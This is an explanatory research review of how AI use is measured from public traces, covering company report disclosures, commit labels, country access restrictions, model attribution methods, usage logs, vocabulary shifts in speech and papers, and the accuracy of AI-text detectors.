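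Among companies that run critical infrastructure, 21% of energy reports described AI use and 20% mentioned AI risk. In data infrastructure, 55% of the 20 reports described AI use, but only two mentioned AI risk. A regulator looking for neglected risks might start with data infrastructure, although 20 reports are too few to establish a pattern.

### Suppliers and harm

Annual reports could help regulators notice when many companies depend on the same AI supplier. Microsoft appeared in 98 of the reports from 2025, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38. In another 65 reports, the company indicated that it relied on an outside supplier but did not name it.

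These counts are weak evidence of dependence. Fewer than a third of the reports that mentioned AI named a supplier, and companies may prefer to name a well-known one. A company that buys a Microsoft product built on an OpenAI model may not mention OpenAI.

Companies almost never reported harm from AI in their annual reports. The model found nine passages about past AI incidents in seven of the 9,821 reports. Jaworski and Sutton read the passages and found that only five, from four reports, described real incidents. That is too few to be a realistic count of AI incidents at 1,362 companies over six years. The researchers conclude that annual reports are unsuitable for tracking incidents, and that court filings, enforcement records and incident databases are better sources.

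### Separating a company's own use from talk about AI

American research shows that a simple keyword search can exaggerate companies' use of AI. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* (2026) covers 185,551 documents and sorts companies' statements into three groups: claims about the company's own AI with supporting evidence, weak claims about its own AI, and text with no valid claim about its own AI. The last group includes other organisations' plans and acronyms that happen to look like AI terms.

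In a sample that people checked, 49.3% of keyword matches were well-supported claims, compared with 94.0% of the documents that the full classification labeled as well supported. The share of companies with a keyword match in a given year was typically 21.3 percentage points higher than the share with a supported claim. These precision figures don't show how many genuine claims the full classification missed, so the gap can't be treated purely as a count of false matches.

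The main source of error in keyword searches changed between 2015 and 2025. In the early years, most false matches were unrelated acronyms. Later, most were companies' comments on other firms' AI or on AI in general. A researcher who excluded unrelated acronyms and tested the search on documents from 2016 might therefore still overestimate AI use in 2025.

Companies' vague claims about AI use tend to precede concrete ones, but they are not a necessary early stage of adoption, since 77% of the companies with a well-supported claim had never made a weak one before.

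Under the stricter measure, companies that made claims about their own AI were also more likely to have AI patents published afterwards, while AI keyword counts alone had no detectable association with patents. However, the stricter measure didn't help predict patents at companies outside the group used to build the model, so it isn't yet dependable for forecasting what companies will do, though it describes what they say about themselves better than keyword counts do.

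### Why companies exaggerate or stay quiet

Even a perfect classifier would measure only what companies chose to publish, and companies have a reason to exaggerate their AI use when investors are enthusiastic about AI. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* counts 23 AI-related actions in federal court since 2000 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. The vast majority were over misconduct tied to purported stock-market launches, and lawsuits about ordinary corporate filings remain rare. A false claim enters this count only if the SEC finds it and decides to sue, so the count is a poor guide to how often companies overstate their AI use.

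A company can also give a misleading impression without saying anything false, by talking about the future. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analyses 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors and answer analysts' questions. About 95% of the sentences that connect AI with productivity refer to future gains. A keyword search would count these sentences as signs of current AI use.

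Other incentives lead companies to disclose too little. Detailed statements about AI can reveal commercial plans to competitors, and a company that describes a specific weakness may later face a lawsuit over it. Some uses also seem too minor to mention. If office staff use a chatbot to tidy their emails, the board may not know or may not think shareholders would care. Yotzov and colleagues' survey found that 69% of firms used AI, well above the 45.2% in British annual reports. The two groups of companies differ, but the gap is consistent with many companies using AI without mentioning it.

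The incentives also help explain why companies often mention AI risks but rarely report harm. A general warning about AI has almost no downside and may protect a company if something goes wrong, while admitting harm invites questions. Jaworski and Sutton add that boards may not know enough yet to be specific. A rule in the UK's governance code may provide a test of this explanation. For financial years starting in 2026, boards that apply the code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked. If companies have been keeping detailed information about their AI controls private, more of it may appear in the next reports.

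### Did AI draft the company's report?

Some of the evidence on AI drafting comes from the construction "it's not just X, it's Y", which chatbots overuse. The financial magazine Barron's searched press releases, regulatory filings and call transcripts for variations on it. The Decoder's *Corporate America's favorite ChatGPT phrase doubled twice since 2024* (2026) reports that matches held steady at just under 50 a year in 2022 and 2023, then rose to 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025. Fortune (2026) gives examples from a bank's shareholder letter and from remarks by the chief executive of Synopsys, a chip-design software company.

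The timing suggests that chatbots influenced corporate language, but the count isn't enough to estimate how common AI use is. It isn't adjusted for the total number of documents, so some of the growth could come from a larger collection. Most AI-assisted filings won't contain this phrase, and executives may have picked it up from other people's AI writing. As a minimum estimate, the excess of about 160 documents over the earlier level would be a tiny share of any large collection.

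Company filings would allow a better study because many companies have published a report every year for decades. Researchers could compare each company's current style with its own past instead of with an average for all companies. They could also compare the two parts of an earnings call, in which executives usually read out prepared remarks and then answer questions live. If words typical of AI became more common in the prepared remarks but not in the answers, AI drafting would be a better explanation than a general change in how executives talk.

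A company may copy most of its risk section from the previous year, so a low AI share for the whole report could hide heavy AI use in the new paragraphs. Researchers could compare consecutive reports and test only the text that changed. They would also need to account for AI drafts that match the company's usual style, since a model can easily work from last year's report.

The research group Epoch AI has designed a detector test that covers part of this problem. It runs Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human writing, text that a model wrote from a prompt of a few words, and text that a model wrote in imitation of a particular author. An AI passage counts as detected only if the detector returns a plain "AI" verdict, so a "mixed" verdict counts as a miss. This rule is sensible for text that a model wrote alone, but "mixed" may be the correct verdict for a company report that a finance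 team, lawyers and a model wrote together. A study of such reports would have to count mixed verdicts.

AI drafting could also affect the other two measurements. If a company asks a model to list the risks it should disclose, the model may well suggest a paragraph about AI. Some of the growth in vague AI warnings could then be AI-written text from companies that had never considered the risk themselves. Researchers could check this by comparing a detector's results on passages about AI risk with its results on older topics in the same reports, such as exchange rates or pensions.

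## Where AI is used, for what tasks and with which models

Marker words, mixture models and detectors mostly produce an overall figure, such as the share of papers with signs of AI help. To find out where the users are, what they wanted from AI and which model they used, researchers need more information and a separate argument for each question.

### Place: affiliations and developer profiles

Scientific papers are the easiest documents to assign to a country, because authors list their institutions. Software can extract these affiliations and match them to countries. Researchers need a rule for papers with authors in several countries. Holzwarth and colleagues, for example, assigned biomedical papers to the first author's country. Affiliations show where the authors work, but not which of them used AI.

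Developers are harder to locate because the location field on GitHub profiles is optional. Commits also record the time zone set on the programmer's computer, which narrows down the region but can't distinguish Germany from Nigeria in winter. Country comparisons based on code, such as Daniotti and colleagues' ranking of American Python developers as first in AI use, therefore cover only people whose location the researchers could work out.

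The share of repositories with signs of agent files also varies by owner. Robbes and colleagues found them in 25.8% of Microsoft's 938 repositories, 9.9% of Google's 629 and 2.3% of the 132 owned by HashiCorp, a maker of cloud software. All 48 repositories of the ioBroker project had them, and adoption there happened almost overnight, so one decision by an organisation can look like dozens of independent ones when repositories are counted separately.

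### ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer it

Scientists' affiliations can reveal AI use that a provider's own country figures miss. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and early users needed an IP address and phone number from a permitted country to open an account. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether scientists in restricted countries used it anyway.

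The study covered about 234,000 biomedical preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and a sample of 106,000 from arXiv, all posted between 2019 and March 2024. A preprint counted as restricted only if none of its authors worked in a country with access to ChatGPT. Which countries had access changed over time. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023, and Saudi Arabia gained access that August.

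To detect ChatGPT use, the researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before its release, using six different prompts, and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. In tests on other abstracts, the classifier correctly identified 96% of the polished biomedical abstracts and wrongly flagged 2% of the originals. For arXiv abstracts, the figures were 93% and 4%.

In August 2023, the study flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with access to ChatGPT. More than 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the study is mainly about China. China's rate was already high before Baidu opened Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese chatbot, to the general public at the end of August 2023. Google's chatbot had country restrictions similar to ChatGPT's.

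Bao and colleagues point to a trade in accounts, phone numbers and proxy servers, which hide a user's location. If a scientist in Shanghai connects through a proxy in Japan, the provider's logs may record the session as coming from Japan. If the provider recognises the proxy, it may exclude the session from its country figures. In both cases, the affiliation on the scientist's paper still shows that they work in Shanghai.

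The claim that use was *higher* where OpenAI blocked access calls for more caution. The table shows the percentage-point difference in the share of preprints flagged between restricted countries and others. The first two rows are adjusted for subject and month.

| Preprints compared | December 2022 to early February 2023 | December 2022 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, all countries | 0.0 | +7.9 |
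| arXiv, all countries | −2.1 | +2.2 |
| Asian countries where English isn't an official language | −0.7 | +2.2 |

ChatGPT had no major public rival in the first period, so scientists who used a model almost certainly used ChatGPT, but few had started using it. The −2.1 for arXiv probably has little to do with the block. Before ChatGPT existed, the classifier already flagged 4.5% of arXiv preprints from countries with access and 2.8% of those from other countries, and this difference in false positives accounts for most of the gap. The same difference would make the +2.2 for the longer period too small, but by then some authors may have used other models.

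Language could also explain the higher use in restricted countries, probably because people who find English difficult have more reason to use a chatbot. The difference doesn't seem to come from the classifier mistaking non-native English for AI text, since its false-alarm rates in biomedical preprints from before ChatGPT were similar, at 2.4% for restricted countries and 2.0% for the rest. To test whether the need for language help matters, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Restricted countries still had higher use over the longer period, but the gap was much smaller than in biomedical preprints worldwide, so the need for language help probably explains part of the larger gap.

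Later figures fit that explanation. In Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for 2025, South Korea, which has access to ChatGPT, ranked slightly above China. By then Chinese scientists had good domestic models, so the 2025 comparison doesn't test the effect of the block. The 2023 data are good evidence that Chinese scientists used ChatGPT despite the block. They are weak evidence that Chinese scientists used it more than scientists elsewhere for research overall, because the classifier covered only abstracts and scientists elsewhere may have used ChatGPT more for tasks such as programming.

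### Purpose: what programmers ask agents to do

Commits are unusually informative about purpose because programmers, or their agents, describe each change in a message. Many projects start these messages with a standard prefix, such as "feat" for a new feature or "fix" for a repair. Robbes and colleagues randomly sampled 790 commits from about 90,000 that Claude Code had signed. The prefix gave the type of change in 513 of them. Two researchers independently classified the other 277 and agreed on 250 before discussing the rest.

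| Type of change | Claude Code commits | Human commits |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 35.7% | 17% |
| Bug fix | 29.9% | 27% |
| Documentation | 10.9% | similar |
| Restructuring existing code | 9.9% | similar |
| Routine maintenance | 7.1% | 31% |
| Tests | 5.4% | similar |
| Formatting | 1.1% | similar |

The human figures come from Zeng and colleagues' earlier study of 88,704 commits. Features were about twice as common among the agent's commits as among the human ones. That difference is far too large to be sampling error, which is about 3 points either way for the agent's 35.7%.

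The two samples come from different projects, so the difference between them doesn't mean that developers prefer to give agents new features. Agents are most common in young projects, which have more features left to build, and simple automated scripts already handle much routine maintenance, such as updating software libraries. The 5.4% also understates how often agents write tests, because a commit that adds a feature and its tests counts only as a feature.

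The mix of tasks may help explain why agents' commits are larger. Commits with an agent's label were 36% less likely than human commits to add only one to five lines and almost twice as likely to add more than a thousand.

Many developers seem to use Claude for work in programming languages they don't know well. In the month of their first commit with Claude's label, the developers whom Quispe and Xu followed worked in 2.5 more languages than otherwise expected, compared with an average of 0.9 before. Those who had previously worked in few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with broader experience. However, a new project could have led developers both to start using Claude and to take up new languages.

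### What a document's type can't show

Most documents have nothing like a commit message to describe what AI was used for, so a document's type identifies the activity but usually not the task within it. For example, AI wording in a peer review shows that someone used AI while reviewing, but not whether the model judged the paper or edited the reviewer's sentences.

Estimates based on wording also favour tasks that produce text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of 207,049 research sessions with Claude, and for 48.1% of those in Claude Code. Counting marker words in papers does not detect this use, though it may matter more to the science than a polished abstract.

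### Model: from names to guesses

The strongest public evidence of which model someone used is a name in a commit label. Claude's co-author line names a model family, but many labels name only a tool. Copilot and Cursor can both run models from several companies, so their labels don't identify the model. Guidance files are weaker evidence because different agents can use the same file. Many agents now use AGENTS.md, which was originally Codex's file, so Robbes and colleagues could only guess that about 6,000 projects used Codex. A third of the projects for which they could date adoption had marks from at least two tools, so the shares of different tools add up to more than 100%.

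Company reports are weaker evidence of which model a company uses, since one that names Microsoft as its AI supplier may be using an OpenAI model. When a document mentions no supplier or model, the only evidence left is its writing style.

ATLAS, a system from Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, shows how attribution by style can work. The researchers adapted one language model separately to texts from five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral. Each adapted version learned to predict how its family writes. To attribute a new text, ATLAS checks which version predicts it best, token by token. With only two families, A and B, and leaving out some details, the score for A is

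$$R_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \min\left(1, \frac{p_A(t)}{p_B(t)}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $p_A(t)$ and $p_B(t)$ are the probabilities that the two versions give to token $t$. The score for B swaps the two probabilities. The limit of 1 stops a single odd token from deciding the result. Suppose version A gives nine of ten tokens a probability of 0.5 each and version B gives them 0.4, but A gives the tenth 0.0001 and B gives it 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities would favour B by a factor of about 670. The formula scores A at 0.90 and B at 0.82, so ATLAS would choose A, which predicted nine of the ten tokens better.

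ATLAS named the right model family 99.7% of the time on model versions and kinds of text it had seen in training. Accuracy fell to 98.0% on new kinds of text, 84.3% on new versions of the same families, and 74.3% when both were new. Researchers studying a real corpus will often face both at once, because people switch to new models as companies release them.

General-purpose models can also identify the source of a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies, then asked other models to name the source of each text without giving them a list of candidates.

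| Model making the guess | Right company, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right company, texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The best guessers almost always identified the developer when a text came from one of the three largest American companies, but they could not reliably identify the exact model version. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, and usually chose an older model from the same company instead.

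### Unfamiliar models and edited text

Guessers' mistakes about unfamiliar models follow a pattern. The three best guessers attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. They attributed most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT. One possible reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's output and it picks up some of that model's style. A guesser may also name a well-known model when it doesn't recognise a text. Desai and colleagues think this second explanation accounts for most of the open models' texts attributed to Claude, but they found distinctive features of Claude's style in Kimi K3's writing.

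Attribution also depends on which model families are available as answers. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 77% of texts by an earlier model, Kimi K2.6, to Moonshot. A version of ATLAS trained only on GPT, Claude and Gemini assigned 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude, because Moonshot wasn't an option. Ko and colleagues, who trained that version, leave handling families outside the training data to future work.

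Such errors could badly distort an estimate of market share. If Claude wrote 400 documents in a corpus and Kimi K3 wrote 600, a classifier that identifies every Claude text correctly but assigns 89% of the Kimi texts to Claude would attribute 934 documents to Claude. For now, a classifier could easily mistake a Chinese model's text for an American model's. Atkinson and O'Bryan call reliable identification of model families the most important improvement their study of government documents still needs, partly because it could show whether a state relies on foreign or domestic models.

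Editing can also make attribution harder. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that one attribution method, based on patterns in a model's internal activity, became less accurate when another model paraphrased the texts. A watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider adds to its model's output, largely survived the paraphrasing, but outsiders can use one only if the provider has added it. Ko and colleagues also leave text that people and models wrote together to future work. Their 74.3% is therefore probably too high for published documents, which people have often edited.

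### What provider logs measure

Provider logs record which model was used and usually contain enough of the conversation to classify its purpose. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations in its chat product and Cowork, its agent for office work, by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common result (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and personal or practical guidance (11%). About a third of conversations produced some kind of written document, and another sixth produced code or other technical work.

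Only about half of the conversations therefore produced something that the user could plausibly publish, and much of that half consists of emails and internal reports. The typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session for the same purpose had one human prompt.

Logs can also show what people in different places use AI for. In 2025, Anthropic found that people in Brazil used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average. Conversation records also provided the evidence that ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had shifted away from writing and technical help.

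Microsoft's AI User Share estimates the share of a country's working-age population that uses AI. Microsoft starts from anonymous usage data and adjusts for differences in access to computers and use of phones. The measure covers 147 economies and tends to be higher in richer ones. People who use Microsoft products may not be typical of their country's population.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies often publish analyses of their own questions rather than those of outside researchers. In a pilot, the company let three outside groups design studies of its usage data, but Anthropic staff collected the data.

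### Two country rankings that disagree

Anthropic's country index compares a country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population in the places the index covers:

$$\text{usage index} = \frac{\text{share of Claude use}}{\text{share of working-age population}}$$

Anthropic measures each country's Claude use relative to its population, and a value of 1 means that people use Claude as much as the population would predict. In September 2025, Anthropic reported values of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada and 0.27 for India. A country with low use per person can still have high total use if its population is large, and India was among the five countries with the most total use in the January 2026 edition. In that edition, Anthropic (2026) also found that use per person rises with national income.

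The next table compares Claude use with Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for biomedical papers. The Australian ranking comes from Tarre (2026), *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*.

| Country | Claude use in 2026 reports | Biomedical papers from 2025 with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Among the top five in total use | 85% |
| China | Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there | 82% |
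| Australia | First per person, over six times the expected level | 31% |
| United Kingdom | Among the top five in total use | 28% |

South Korea ranks high on both measures, but Australia and the United Kingdom rank high only in Claude use.

The simplest explanation is that the two columns measure different activities. An Australian who asks Claude for a recipe or a piece of code raises the Claude figure but not the paper estimate. Language matters mainly for the paper estimates, because it affects how much help authors need and how well they edit out AI wording. The paper estimates also cover help from any company's model, while the Claude figures measure only Claude use. The Claude ranking includes only supported countries, so it leaves out China, whose scientists still publish papers.

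Income also affects the measures differently. People in richer countries use Claude more, but the estimate for papers covers only people with the training and equipment to publish research. A low score for Claude use per person in India therefore doesn't imply that Indian scientists rarely use AI.

Anthropic's classifier already identifies conversations that produce academic papers. Anthropic could make the comparison much closer by counting these conversations by country and dividing by the number of papers each country publishes. If South Korea still ranked far above Australia, the difference in marker words would more likely reflect a real difference in use than better editing by native speakers.

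## When a trace does not match actual use

If native English speakers are better at editing out AI's favourite words, a country ranking based on those words partly measures editing skill. Counting the words more accurately can't fix this kind of error, because the link between AI use and its traces has changed or differs between groups. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes the same problem with self-driving cars. California's reports recorded how often test cars dropped out of self-driving mode, but companies tested on different roads, so a lower count didn't mean a safer car.

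### People pick up AI's vocabulary

People who read a lot of AI text may start to use its words themselves. Marker words then become more common in text written without AI, and estimates of AI use come out too high. Researchers can't tell from written documents how often this happens, since any particular "delve" could have come from a model, so they have looked at speech.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied English-language podcasts, and their data now run to April 2026. They kept 824,634 episodes (about 737,000 hours) in which at least two speakers took turns and a classifier trained on human ratings judged the speech mostly spontaneous.

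For each month, they calculated the share of episodes that contained a given word. They compared this share with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. They built the mix from words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and left out close synonyms, whose use ChatGPT might also have changed.

In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was 44% above its control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. It was about 30% above in education and business podcasts, 9% above in a sample of all categories, and slightly below in sports. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts.

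An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to cause such a change. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break with unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 participants noticed the pattern. The effect was about as large as in studies of two people talking. However, the experiment measured the effect only minutes later, and for everyday words participants already knew.

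*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a smaller shift in 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. The sample had equal numbers of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms barely changed. Longer episodes of one podcast, *Lex Fridman*, raised its share of the total words from about a fifth to nearly a third, so a change in its guests or topics could account for some of the shift.

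Imitation on this scale can't explain the rise of rare marker words in scientific papers. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many biomedical abstracts as expected in 2024, while the use of "delve" in speech rose by less than half. Estimates based on common words are more vulnerable to imitation. The word "these", with an expected frequency of 33%, gave a minimum AI share of 25% for biomedical abstracts in December 2025. If imitation had made people a tenth more likely to use the word, the expected frequency would be about 36% and the minimum AI share 22%. If it had made them a fifth more likely, the minimum would be 17%.

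Nobody has measured how much people imitate AI's use of "these". Among common marker words in the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, "significant" rose by 17%, but the adjective "potential" fell by 12% and "crucial" by 25%. Researchers could better estimate the error by counting their marker words in recent text written without AI, such as supervised exam answers.

### People avoid the words they have heard about

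Once a word becomes known as a sign of AI, writers may delete it from an AI draft or stop using it. Estimates based on that word are then too low.

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked words in the abstracts of 1.29 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. Several studies in March and April 2024 had named words that ChatGPT overuses, including "intricate", "realm" and "pivotal". These words started to become less common in April. "Significant" and "additionally", which had attracted less attention, continued to become more common. The words "is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than people do, continued to become less common.

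The decline could also have come from new models that use the publicised words less. Geng and Trotta consider this less likely because the decline began before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That is good evidence that newer models didn't cause the first few weeks of the decline, but they probably contributed later, since Yakura and colleagues found that OpenAI's later models used "delve" much less.

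Podcasts provide separate evidence of avoidance. "Delve" peaked in speech around mid-2024 and then fell below its control, by 15% in science and technology and by 35% in the sample of all categories. If speakers had only encountered the word less often, they would probably have returned to their old habits, so the further drop suggests that some people now avoid it.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) analyses 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, a major conference on how people interact with computers. The frequencies of "delve" and "underscore" diverged in these papers, as they did in astronomy papers.

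| Uses per 10,000 words in CHI papers | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| "Underscore" | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

But the papers didn't return to their old style. Their score on a standard reading-ease scale fell 5 points between 2025 and 2026, more than it fell from 1982 to 2020.

Few words rise and then fall. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 14,484 words in 2.5 million scientific papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 words surged, 71 rose and then dropped, and 199 declined. An estimate that pools hundreds of words is therefore much less affected by avoidance than one based on a few well-known words.

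Ordinary editing also seems to leave many marker words in place. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI drafts to match their personal style but did not often remove words associated with AI. Gray points out that words AI underuses are especially useful markers, because an author can easily replace a word known to be typical of AI, but adding missing words naturally is harder. The words Bekkerman and colleagues found to be declining include "good" and "happen".

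Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear whether imitation or avoidance has the larger effect on written text, and no study has measured this. The balance probably differs between words and settings. "Showcase", for example, returned to its old level in CHI papers but stayed elevated in podcasts. Holzwarth and colleagues believe that both effects are smaller and slower than the effect of direct AI editing. The podcast results support this for rare words up to 2024, but they don't show whether it holds for the common words that dominate newer estimates.

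### The human baseline gets older

Even if nobody imitated or avoided AI, estimates would become less certain every year, because researchers have to project human writing further from the last years without chatbots. Suppose they fit a straight line to $n$ years with an average date of $\bar{x}$, and $s$ is the typical scatter of those years around the line. The standard error of the line in a later year $x_0$ is

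$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

For a line fitted to 2018–2022, the average date is 2020 and the sum in the denominator is 10. The standard error is 1.0 times $s$ in 2023, 1.9 times in 2026 and 3.2 times in 2030. So the uncertainty triples between 2023 and 2030 even if human writing stays on the same line.

A trace's earlier trend may not continue, and some changes that look like effects of AI began before ChatGPT. In a typical year between 1990 and 2018, 1.6% of CHI paper titles contained at least one of 15 verbs associated with AI. The share reached 6.0% in 2021 and 14.7% in 2025. Researchers who used the years up to 2018 as their baseline would attribute the whole increase to AI, although a third of it had happened by 2021.

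The choice of years can also change how a trend is interpreted. Bekkerman and colleagues found that vocabulary in computer-science papers became more varied from 2015, levelled off around 2020 to 2022, and began to diversify again in 2023. The recent rise looks like an effect of chatbots if it is compared only with 2020–2022, but like a return to the earlier trend if it is compared with the whole period since 2015.

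Changes in format can produce false signals too. Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, but Bekkerman and colleagues traced much of this to standard statements about licences and authors' contributions. In papers from the CHI conference, a publisher's copyright notice made shared phrases appear to decline, and the decline disappeared when the researchers removed the notice.

An old baseline can make an estimate too high or too low. To check for this, researchers can fit several plausible baselines and publish the full range of results, remove standard text, and repeat the analysis with neutral words. None of these checks would catch a change in human style that began after 2022 and mainly affected words that AI uses more often than people do.

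### Detectors and different kinds of writers

Detectors can also misjudge some writers more often than others. Liang reports that in 2023, seven detectors misjudged more than half of the exam essays by non-native speakers but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged many more of them. The detectors were apparently treating plain, predictable wording as a sign of AI.

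Some free detectors still have this problem. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an English editing service. On texts from 2018 to 2022, the false-alarm rate was 0.0% for Binoculars, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT, 88% for RADAR and 100% for a simple test of word predictability. Human editing lowered MAGE's rate from 17% to 8% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25% to 32%. The study has no comparison group of native speakers, so a high rate may mean that a detector is bad at academic prose in general.

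Leading commercial detectors make far fewer false alarms. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them on 1,992 human passages from six genres, including news, novels and restaurant reviews. Epoch AI's 2026 test used 495 passages by well-known writers. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

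| False alarms on human text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, range across genres | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% | not tested |

These results are much better than those from 2023, but none of the three tests compares native with non-native writers, so they don't show that the gap between the two groups has closed. Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, has reported a significant gap only for texts shorter than 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The same paper raises the concern that detectors may misjudge autistic writers, but the evidence for this is so far anecdotal.

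The low false-alarm rates also depend on counting only clear "AI" verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts were also counted, and that Pangram's rose sharply when "mixed" verdicts were. Neither detector gave a "mixed" verdict on any of Epoch AI's human-written passages, so results from professional writers may not apply to students.

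Differences between fields are hard to interpret in recent texts. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged none of the older abstracts, but 2% of chemistry abstracts and 27% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram also detected a larger share of AI-edited abstracts in theology (92%) than in chemistry (74%), but correcting for this only changes the flagged shares to about 3% for chemistry and 29% for theology. Theologians may use AI more in their abstracts, or human theology writing may have moved closer to AI's style. We can't tell which explanation is right from Pangram's clean record on older abstracts.

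If a detector produces more false alarms for one group, the estimate for that group is too high and comparisons with other groups are misleading. The best check is to measure false alarms on each group's texts from before ChatGPT and then correct for them as the most careful studies of the web do.

### New models, edited text and reworded text

Older detectors and word lists can miss text from new models, but commercial detectors have kept up fairly well with text that comes straight from a model. In Jabarian and Imas's test with four models from 2025, Pangram missed at most 2% of AI passages in any genre and GPTZero at most 7%. The researchers chose each detector's threshold separately for each genre, using the same texts they tested it on. That favours the detectors, since someone studying a new corpus doesn't know the best threshold. But Epoch AI ran three detectors at default settings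 on text from newer models, and they missed at most 1% of the texts written from a basic prompt.

The detectors were less accurate when the models imitated a particular author. Pangram missed 10% of these passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, the three missed between 24% and 29%.

A detector that catches AI text reworded by one program may miss AI text reworded by another. Jabarian and Imas found that one such program had little effect on Pangram but more on the other detectors. Karr and colleagues later tested a different program, and Pangram and GPTZero both missed nearly all of the text it reworded.

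Deliberate disguise probably has little effect on estimates for most scientific papers, whose authors may use AI openly and have little reason to hide it. It matters much more when estimating use by people who sell fake papers or break a ban on AI. A detector can therefore estimate ordinary use reasonably well and still miss most misuse.

Honest editing is a more common source of error. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares human texts with AI-written and AI-edited ones. The AI-written texts had a more varied vocabulary and higher entropy (more even use of words) than the human texts. AI editing made vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered entropy. The study's stylistic measures could separate AI-edited text from AI-written text, but were much less effective at separating it from human text.

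Detection rates also depend on the instructions given to the model. Pangram classified only about 3% of carefully polished peer reviews as AI-generated, but it flagged 64% of the older abstracts in Karr and colleagues' study after a model had rewritten them to improve the prose. A single sensitivity figure for "AI-edited text" therefore means little. Researchers need to test detectors on the kinds of editing that people in their corpus actually do, and repeat the tests as new models come out.

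### Use that leaves no text, and people who publish none

Estimates from public text leave out AI systems that run inside organisations, such as bank software that recommends which loans to refuse. They also leave out AI help with reading and checking papers, which many ICML reviewers reported using.

Bekkerman and colleagues found that reference lists in biomedical papers have been growing faster in recent years, and suggest that researchers now use language models to search the literature. The evidence for this is weak, because reference lists were growing long before chatbots. In CHI papers, the median rose from 24 references in 2010 to 57 in 2020 and 91 in 2026, partly because CHI stopped counting references towards its page limit in 2016.

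A field may also use AI more than its papers indicate. Bekkerman and colleagues found almost no change in the vocabulary of mathematics papers, where formal notation leaves less room for the words that AI uses unusually often. A mathematician could use a model to look for a proof and publish a paper with none of those words.

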